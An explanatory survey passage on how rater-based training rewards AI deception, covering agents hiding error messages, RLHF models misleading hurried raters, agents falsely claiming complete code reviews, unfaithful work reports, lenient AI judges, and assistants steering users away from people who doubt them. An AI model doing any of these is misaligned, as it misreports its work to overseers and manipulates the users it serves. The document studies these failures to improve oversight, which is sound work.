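The proof is accurate and leaves the rater better informed, but the user is worse off. This is overjustification, and training favors it as long as the penalty for giving the proof is less than 0.1. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting work that would take 15 minutes to explain, leaving no time to plan next steps.

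The rater has the same belief about silence in both examples, which is too trusting for the first agent and too suspicious for the second. Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between observed and true return disappears if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. Such a rater would give silence 0.7 in the first example and 1 in the second. But training keeps changing the policy, so the rater would have to keep relearning it.

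### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues' examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. A failed CUDA installation loses the user 5 points. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so that a failure doesn't show in the log, but hiding a failure loses the user a further r points.

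When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. If CUDA is worth attempting, training favors discarding the errors whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 5, the rater has to be more than 50% suspicious for open logging to earn more reward. In small simulations, the learned behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted.

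A rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose CUDA is so unlikely to install that the agent should stop after the drivers. A suspicious enough rater gives the log a low rating, because it looks the same as one that hides a failed installation. Training then favors attempting the installation with open logging, even though it will probably fail, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than a log that might be hiding one.

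The theory's definition of deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024), Emmons, who worked on the theory, explains that it translates a plain-English definition of deception into mathematics. More overestimation represents causing false beliefs, and a higher observed return represents doing so in pursuit of something other than the truth. Neither condition refers to the model's goals or knowledge, so an agent that happened to discard error messages, and kept doing it because the ratings were good, would count as deceptive.

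### Can developers correct for what raters believe?

If a developer knows what behavior the rater believed they saw, the developer can apply the rating to that behavior instead of to what the AI actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the raters thought they had seen a grasp could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward actual grasps.

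In the first numerical example, open reports show that success is worth 1 point more than failure. If only success matters, the developer can treat the 0.9 for silence as the rater's guess and reward each silent attempt based on its actual result. This requires the training system to have a record of the result, but not the rater.

But suppose hiding the result might matter in itself. The developer then has two unknown values and one equation:

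0.9 × (value of a silent success) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = 0.9

Values of 1 and 0 fit the ratings, but so do 0.5 and 4.5. A model trained on the second pair would learn to fail and hide the failure. More ratings don't help, because raters with this belief would give the same ratings under either pair.

In general, ambiguity remains if the true rewards could change in a way that affects the returns but leaves all of the rater's belief-weighted averages the same, apart from a constant added to everything. Lang and colleagues write the condition for no ambiguity as

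ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Γ adds up the rewards in each attempt to give its return, and B averages those returns, weighted by the rater's beliefs. The condition can hold even when some attempts look identical to the rater, because the same situations also occur in other attempts that the rater can tell apart.

In the CUDA example, the ratings leave the return ambiguous, since a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. In a similar example, where the agent could produce a long log to prove that it had installed a package, the ratings determine the return. The researchers simulated four settings across these two examples. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when there is no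 ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

The researchers chose the simulated raters' beliefs, but nobody can list a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore suggest modeling beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The developer's model doesn't have to match the rater's exactly, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the rater's could. Lang and Forré propose adapting large AI models for this, but their theoretical paper doesn't test the idea. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes also accounting for what the rater believes the agent can do.

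### When withholding information helps

An assistant may also withhold information for the user's benefit. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the human's goals but has to learn what they are. The paper calls an action *observation-interfering* if the human learns less from it than from another action with otherwise identical effects.

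An assistant rewarded for the result of the human's decision often has good reason to reveal errors. In one example, a software installation works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. With logging off, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the human shouldn't run it. With logging on, the human runs it only after a successful installation, for an average gain of half a point. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. The information is valuable here because it helps the human make a better decision, whereas in RLHF the reward is the rater's impression.

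The researchers found three reasons to interfere anyway:

- **The assistant knows something it can't communicate.** A user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. It removes the rest from the list. If it could send a message at no cost, it wouldn't need to do this.
- **The assistant needs to learn a preference.** A user chooses between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors. The assistant disguises one as a graphics machine to find out which kind the user prefers for later jobs. A user who could simply state the preference would make this unnecessary.
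- **The user makes mistakes.** A short summary identifies the better of two command options, while the full manual also gives the exact benefit, which is equally likely to be 1 or 7. In the researchers' model of human error, people make more mistakes when the difference looks small. With their settings, the summary leads to an average benefit of about 3.93 and the manual to 3.86.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. A user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. So a developer who penalized every omission would also penalize useful summaries. Telling raters what the assistant leaves out, and why, would address the problem more directly.

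### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

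| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The raters weren't making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

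Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed the findings in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that the answer was missing in about 86–88% of cases, so it had little chance of learning to be right but could still learn to be persuasive. The original paper mentions neither limitation. Its authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluation is also limited in practice.

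The critics reran the version with the general reward model. When they let both models see the full passage, used a newer base model and made other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises while correctness doesn't, so accuracy that stays near chance doesn't rule out misleading arguments.

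The dispute affects how to interpret the reading results. A model trained to score well with a reward model that wasn't given the passage also produced arguments that fooled people who had three minutes to look at it. It's less clear that the model learned this from hurried people's ratings. The reward model built for the task was trained on judgments from people with no time limit. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users often spend only about a minute, but the missing passage could explain its results too.

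The programming result is better evidence about hurried raters. Students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitates a rater who could have checked harder cases but didn't. The critics found flaws in this experiment too, including that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, but they didn't rerun the training.

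They also don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead).

### Hidden evidence and unread evidence

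A rater can miss a fault because the evidence wasn't shown or because the rater didn't examine it. In the café story, someone who reads only the conversation can't see the search for rents. The guess of 300 cups is in the conversation, but a hurried rater may miss it. The two cases are equivalent in the theory, since the rater has a belief instead of knowledge in both, but they need different remedies.

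Giving raters more time or higher pay doesn't reveal hidden evidence, so the developer has to show them more. Lang and colleagues give an example in which two actions look identical and no way of choosing between observations can teach the agent to take the better one. The rerun of the reading experiment also supports showing raters more, because accuracy was near chance without the full passage and 72% with it. However, the critics restored the passage for the reward model and the model in training at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the judge's view mattered by itself.

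Li and colleagues train a second model, the monitor, to read an agent's full record and look for deception, while a verifier checks the monitor's claims. The monitor receives c points for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −c for anything else. A correct answer therefore scores at least c points more than a wrong one, and it still scores higher on average if the error in the verifier's average score is always less than c/2. If the penalty for deception also outweighs what the agent gains from it, the agent's best policy is honest.

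Giving raters more evidence can make matters worse if they don't have time to read it. A rater who can't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes can't read 50,000 either. More time, better tools or a pointer to the relevant passage would help more. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models trained on true correctness, which for programs meant passing the full set of tests, misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. The tests were automatic, so nobody had to spend longer reading code.

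Developers can also examine a random sample of attempts thoroughly. In the first numerical example, a hidden failure earns 0.9 and an admitted one earns 0. If a rater checks 10% of silent attempts, hiding a failure earns less on average than admitting it only when the penalty for getting caught exceeds 8.1, or about eight times the value of a success. If the rater checks half of them, a penalty above 0.9 is enough.

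Even a careful rater who has all the evidence may still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the rater can see every line but can't tell whether the argument is correct. That rater needs expertise or a reliable checker, which a longer record or more reading time wouldn't provide.

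## Should an AI agent be judged by its result, its report or its full record?

A rater can judge an AI agent by the work it delivers, its report on that work, or the full record of every command it ran and every file it opened. Suppose the café's ordering app has charged some customers twice. The owner asks a coding agent to fix the fault and check all 30 files that handle payments for similar ones. The agent fixes the fault, and a test confirms the fix. It then opens 18 of the 30 files but reports that it reviewed all the payment code and found nothing else. One of the 12 unopened files contains a rounding error that makes refunds slightly too small.

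| View | What the rater learns | What the rater misses |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The double charge is gone | The refund error, because no test covers it |
| Report | The agent claims a complete review | The 12 files it never opened |
| Full record | The agent opened only 18 files | How the new code will hold up in use |

A rater who sees both the result and the report would still give full marks, because the two don't contradict each other. This is the deceptive inflation described in the previous section. Only the full record shows that the claim is false, and a rater may have to look through hundreds of commands to notice which files are missing from it.

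### How often do agents overstate their work?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents do this. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs after excluding three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. The files always fit within the model's context window, so the agents could have read everything. The researchers did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

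The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this generous measure, the agents left at least one requested file unopened in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge then compared what each agent had delivered with the list of files it had opened.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
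| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent misled the reader, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The likely reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

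As the last row of the table shows, the agents that admitted their gaps missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. A developer who rewarded agents only for the defects they found would still have given these honest agents the lowest scores, and one who rewarded reassuring reports would probably have done the same. Neither reward gives an agent that has skipped some files a reason to admit it.

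Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false claims. Raters may see a convincing report and score it above one that admits a gap. According to the paper, OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its o3 model, blaming graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so short that agents always did what they reported. Raters could then never have rewarded doing the work over merely claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only when a job became long and tedious. If that is the cause, showing raters the full record won't help unless the training tasks are also long enough that an agent might skip some of the work.

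OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that work, and they misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Any honesty the training taught didn't carry over well to long tasks that an agent could have finished, though the training may still have worked on impossible tasks.

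Making agents do more of the work didn't make their reports more honest either. In 1,200 further runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are additional copies that each do part of the review. Requiring subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader, depending on the model.

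These rates apply to demanding reviews and may not be typical of all agent work. The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

### Scoring the report separately

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked each report against the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). The equivalent figure for OverclaimBench was about 55% of all runs, but it counts only misleading accounts of which files the agent had opened.

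Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one developer's program failed because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. But the code discarded every instruction to the database because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but its claim that the edit solved the problem was false. The developer discovered this only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

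The researchers argue that evaluation and training should consider the accuracy of a report separately from the success of the task. An agent can describe a finished job wrongly or an unfinished one accurately. If the report had its own score, the agent working on the café's app would lose reward for claiming a complete review, even though the double charge was gone, and would keep that reward if it admitted skipping 12 files. The score for the work would still need substantial weight, since an agent that does nothing can report that accurately.

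A separate score requires someone to compare the report with the record. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report and look for evidence in the record. On 419 of the sampled reports, it reached an F1 score of 93%, averaged over the two verdicts (faithful and unfaithful). The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both versions received the same record, so the improvement came from telling the model what to look for.

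### Does a confident report sway a judge who can see the code?

False reports would do less damage in training if judges gave them little weight. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested how much weight judges give them in a randomized experiment with 21 agents and 100 real software issues. Three AI judges decided whether an agent's code had resolved an issue, and the project's own tests supplied the reference answer. Each judge assessed each piece of code once by itself, once with the agent's final message about it, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

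Adding the final message barely changed, on average, how often judges accepted code that had failed the tests. The share accepted fell by 1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.5 for GPT-5 mini, and rose by 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error allow for an increase of at most 3.5 points.

Li's judges had the code itself and could check most of the agent's message against it, so this may not conflict with the idea that agents learn to overstate their work because judges believe them. In OverclaimBench, a finished review doesn't show which files the agent skipped, so a judge without the record can't check the agent's claim. Reports probably matter most when nothing else in the evaluation window can contradict them. Neither experiment tested that directly. A simple test would give judges a false claim of a complete review,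 with and without the list of opened files.

The judges were unreliable even when they saw the code. In Li's main analysis, which covered 35 agents and 250 issues and left out the final messages, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of a typical agent's failed attempts, and the other two judges accepted about 66%. On the same issues, all three accepted failed code from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. This comparison is observational, but it suggests that a judge that was good enough for earlier agents may be too lenient with stronger ones.

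The tests are also an imperfect standard. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of the disputed cases using the maintainers' own solutions. Its verdict differed from the test result for 23% of the failed code that most judges had accepted, often because a test seemed to require more than the issue described, and for 49% of the passing code that most judges had rejected. GPT-5.5 may share some of the judges' biases, so these figures don't establish how often the tests were wrong. They do suggest that code can fail the tests despite solving the problem, or pass them without solving it.

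### Do people agree about how well an agent worked?

With the full record, a rater can judge how the agent worked as well as what it achieved. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define the two judgments for agents that operate a web browser. The outcome is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score comes from a list of criteria written for the task:

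process score = points earned / points available

The total counts only criteria that turned out to apply. For example, a criterion about what to do if a product is out of stock counts only if the product was out of stock. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt loses marks for process, because giving up was within its control.

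People find process harder to agree on. Kappa, the measure of agreement from the section on whole conversations, subtracts the matches that two raters would produce by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 80% of runs. If they chose which runs to pass at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84% of runs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

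Rosset and colleagues had at least two trained annotators judge each of 106 browser runs. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was between 0.53 and 0.57 for outcome and between 0.36 and 0.45 for process. The annotators had seen the same runs and criteria, so a difference in what they saw can't explain the lower agreement on process. Judging process is partly a matter of opinion, such as how much effort was enough or whether a detour was a mistake.

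The annotators also missed problems in the material they were shown. After judging each run, they saw an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier pointed out a problem they had overlooked. Some of them may have deferred to a confident explanation. This can't be ruled out because the study had no condition in which people saw deliberately wrong reasoning.

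For each criterion, the verifier selects the most relevant screenshots from the record and examines those. This helps with long runs, where the decisive moment may appear in a single screenshot near the middle. The verifier passed only 1% of the runs that people had judged failures in one dataset and 8% in another, compared with 45% and 60% for WebVoyager, an older method that gives a judge all the screenshots at once. Part of the improvement came from a newer model, which reduced WebVoyager's figures to 10% and 28%. The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the runs that people had judged successful, so an agent trained on its verdicts would often go unrewarded for success, though it would rarely be rewarded for failure.

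### Smaller questions, better agreement

Asking raters about one step at a time can make their judgments of process much more consistent. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet and then adding a chart to it. For every step of an agent's attempt at each task, people recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels.

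| Question about the step | Kappa between two people |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 0.987 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 0.847 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 |

These figures are far above the browser study's 0.36 to 0.45 for process, but the studies differed in more than the wording of their questions. Wang and colleagues discarded tasks with unclear goals and used experienced annotators, who spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Their rules also left little choice about which subgoal a step was aimed at. High agreement doesn't mean the labels capture everything that matters about the work. An agent could complete every subgoal of the café repair and still write code that nobody else can follow.

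Step labels show waste that a check of the final state would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. The labels also distinguish an agent that fails at the first subgoal from one that fails at the ninth, though both would score zero on a final check because neither produced the final document.

The best AI judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, nearly matched people at identifying which subgoal a step was aimed at (97.0 against 98.4 on a 100-point scale). It did much worse than people at judging whether the step made progress (74.7 against 94.1) and whether the subgoal was possible (61.9 against 91.6).

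These judges saw the whole run while they labeled each step. In one test, showing a judge one screenshot at a time made it too lenient. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone and compared two ways of using an AI judge. The judge either assessed the complete run or assessed each screenshot separately, in which case the agent got credit for a criterion if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it.

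| | Whole run | Screenshots one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.77 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met | 79 | 188 |

The rule for combining the judgments probably explains much of the leniency. If the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a criterion on each screenshot, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 50 screenshots is about 64%. The rule also gives credit for things the agent later undoes. If an agent adds the right item to a shopping cart and then removes it, an earlier screenshot still shows the item in the cart. A different rule might have done better, so the result doesn't show that judging single steps is always too lenient.

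### When the full record changes the question

Raters who see more of the record may also start judging something other than the result. Li found an example in simulated customer-service conversations. The reference score checked only whether the database ended up in the correct state, while the AI judges read the whole conversation, including every tool call. The service policy said that an agent shouldn't use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet constantly broke this rule, and GPT-4o seldom did.

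The judge GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. On retail tasks, it scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, although GPT-4o's true success rate was 9 points lower. Someone who cares about the policy might agree with the judge, but someone who wants customers to get their refunds would have chosen the worse agent by relying on its scores. The judge penalized a habit that the reference score did not count, because it could see the rule-breaking in the record and was told to check whether the agent had followed the policy.

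Even a complete transcript isn't always enough to determine what happened. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims and couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't show the relevant state of the work.

### Did this action help, or will the task succeed?

A training experiment in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the question a rater is asked matters as much as what the rater sees. The researchers studied *decision models*, which answer a question with a choice or a score instead of text. They used one called JEV to choose an agent's actions, to judge recorded actions, and to supply scores for training another model.

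Most of the tests took place in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent types commands to complete chores. To put a heated mug on a table, for example, the agent has to find the mug and heat it in the microwave before putting it down.

JEV was bad at choosing actions for chores like this. It completed 70.8% of the chores that involved placing two objects in any order, but only 14.7% of those that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object first. At 116 moments when the agent was standing at the destination with an object that wasn't ready, JEV gave a 64% probability to putting the object down and 15% to a step toward preparing it. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, leaving an instruction such as "heat a mug", the probability of a useful step rose to 78%. JEV could choose useful steps for heating a mug, but including the easier placement in the goal made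 it less likely to choose them.

The researchers then had JEV judge actions in recorded attempts. They showed it either the attempt up to the action or the whole attempt, and asked either whether the action had helped to achieve the goal or whether the task would succeed after it. JEV never saw a success or failure label for the attempt.

Seeing the whole attempt corrected some of the mistakes JEV made when acting. In one recording, the agent put an unheated mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table shows JEV's scores, from 0 to 1, for whether each action helped.

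| Action | Seeing only what came before | Seeing the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around again | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Putting the unheated mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Going to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Opening the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Going to the microwave looks like a detour until the agent heats the mug. Placing the mug too early still scored fairly well, at 0.60, so the wider view reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

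The wider view helped much less when the question was whether the task would succeed. Within an attempt, JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, compared with 0.36 higher when the question was whether the action helped. A judge who can see that an attempt ends in success can reasonably answer "the task will succeed" for every action in it, even the useless ones.

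### From judging to teaching

Liu and colleagues used these scores to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times (eight, in this case) and compares the results. In its basic form, every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, and every action in a failed one gets the same blame. The researchers added an adjustment for each action:

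credit for an action = credit from the result + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score for the group of attempts)

Suppose the average score is 0.5. Opening the microwave, which scored 0.76, then gains 0.13, while looking around again, which scored 0.23, loses about 0.14. The model can therefore learn that opening the microwave was a good idea, even from a failed attempt. Now suppose JEV is given the question about success instead, and it scores every action 0.9 in a successful attempt and 0.1 in a failed one. Every action then gains 0.2 in the successful attempt and loses 0.2 in the failed one, so the adjustment only repeats the information already in the result.

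The researchers also tested the trained models in WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| What JEV saw and was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No JEV scores, result only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Up to the action: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Up to the action: did it help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
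| Whole attempt: did it help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When JEV saw only what came before an action, the choice of question made little difference. A judge that can't see the ending has to predict it, and the prediction can change from one action to the next, so the question about success still gives some information about individual actions. When JEV saw the whole attempt, the choice of question made a 13.6-point difference in ALFWorld. Showing JEV the whole attempt raised the success rate by 4.6 points with the question about helping and lowered it by 9.7 points with the question about success. A developer who had tried only the question about success would have concluded that the judge shouldn't see the whole attempt.

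The question about helping is like the advantage discussed in the section on short clips, because both concern what an action contributed, not how well things turned out overall. Each command in ALFWorld is a step, so the question also avoids a problem with step-level feedback in mathematics, where developers have struggled to define a step.

The best-trained model completed 86.8% of the chores that had to be done in a fixed order. JEV almost always failed this kind of chore when it chose the actions itself. A judge therefore doesn't have to be able to do a task to teach it, at least when the recording shows how each action turned out. Scoring every action cost only $22 to $30 per training run.

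Liu and colleagues took the result-only figures from another paper rather than running that training themselves, so differences in setup could account for part of the improvement from 72.8% to 82.9%. The comparison between the two questions doesn't have this problem. They evaluated each trained model three times but report no repeated training runs, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller gaps. The tasks were also short, with at most 30 actions, and the text showed the effect of nearly every command. In a long software project, the record may not show whether an action helped, because a bug it introduced may not have caused trouble yet.

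### What do users' ratings capture?

Developers can also ask users to rate the agent's work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes collecting ratings of one to five stars from users of a coding agent after each segment of work. Each rating covers more than a single reply but less than a whole project. The user may have read the agent's report and tried the program, but usually hasn't read every command.

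Users know things that a hired rater can't find in the record, such as what they meant by a vague request and whether the program works on their own computer. The developer with the missing database tables only had to restart the server to find out that the agent's claim was false, while a rater would have had to spot the fault in the code.

Users also reveal their opinions in their messages, without giving star ratings. Yang and colleagues compared 849 messages from SWE-chat conversations in which a user had challenged a false or unsupported claim with 849 messages from other conversations. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the first group and 18% of the second. When the researchers left out the messages that first raised the problem, the first group's share was still 31%. Dealing with each problem took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's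 time. A developer could use such complaints to penalize false reports.

That penalty would apply only to false reports that users notice. The researchers chose the first group because someone had objected, so the figures show how people react once they have caught a false claim, but not how many satisfied users had accepted one. The café owner would probably give the agent five stars, since the double charges have stopped and, according to the report, everything else is fine. The rating would reward both the repair and the false claim, and the owner might not notice the refund error until the annual accounts didn't balance.

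Ratings given on the day are an even weaker guide to whether code is easy to maintain. Confusing code makes more work for whoever has to change it later, who may not be the person who gave the stars. An owner who can't program has no way to judge this. Many professional developers wouldn't notice either, because people who describe what they want in plain language and let an agent write the code often review very little of it. Yang and colleagues traced problems only through the recorded conversations, so their data can't show which code failed months later. Cursor's check on whether an agent's edits stay in the code, described earlier, comes closer to measuring lasting value, but it covers too short a time to show whether the code is easy to maintain.

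To test maintainability directly, researchers could take code from sessions with high and low ratings, wait several months, and ask developers who hadn't seen it to make the same kind of change to each program. If the changes took just as long and broke just as many things in both groups, the ratings would contain little information about maintainability. Researchers could test for hidden defects without waiting, by planting errors in the files beforehand, as Smyth and colleagues did, and counting how many remain in the sessions that users rated five stars.

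## Can rewarding longer stretches of behavior cause new harms?

Ratings given the same day as a conversation miss its later effects, so a developer might reward an assistant for how satisfied its user is after many exchanges or many months. But the assistant can change the user during that time. If training credits early replies for later ratings, the assistant can earn more reward by making the user easier to please.

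Suppose the café owner rates every reply. The owner mentions that their sister, an accountant, doubts the figure of 300 cups a day. The assistant can suggest going over the number with her, or it can say that people who have never run a business tend to discourage those who try. The owner is fond of the sister and doesn't much like the second answer, but stops asking her opinion after hearing it. The owner then has no one else's view to weigh against the assistant's encouragement. Two more exchanges follow, about the forecast and the savings. The ratings are illustrative.

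| First reply | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests checking the figure with the sister | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Plays down the sister's doubts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If training credits the first reply with only its own rating, it favors checking with the sister. If it also counts the second rating, the two replies tie at 1.2. If it counts all three, it favors playing down her doubts. With β at 0.1, the formula from the first section multiplies the odds of the good reply by about 7 in the first case and the odds of the bad reply by about 20 in the third. The assistant doesn't need to intend this, because training makes an opening more common when high ratings tend to follow it.

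### When does changing a person pay?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in systems that recommend news. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at predicting its current audience, or by changing that audience into one that is easier to predict.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out how the incentive depends on the training horizon. In one of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over three or more steps, the highest total comes from showing him conspiracy theories every time, although the original Bob would never have wanted to see any. Roughly, influence pays when

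later steps counted × extra reward per step > reward given up while influencing

The researchers prove a version of this for a simple case in which one action changes the person permanently. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than any achievable without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. A longer horizon also lets a model learn kinds of influence that take several steps.

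However, a short horizon doesn't remove every incentive of this kind. Flattery can sway a rater within a single reply. A longer horizon can also help, because it may reveal harms that a short one hides. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that counts only today's click keeps recommending it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all incentives to influence people.

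A developer can also reward longer stretches of behavior by accident. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of models that were meant to maximize only immediate reward, and regularly replaced the worst fifth of each group with copies of the best fifth. In simple tests, this selection often brought back behavior that increased reward only later. In a simulated news service, it also made recommenders change users' interests earlier, faster and more. A company that trains its chatbot on single replies, but keeps whichever version holds users' attention best over a week, is selecting in a similar way. But it has only a handful of versions to choose from, so the selection pressure is probably much weaker than in those experiments.

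### What did training on simulated users show?

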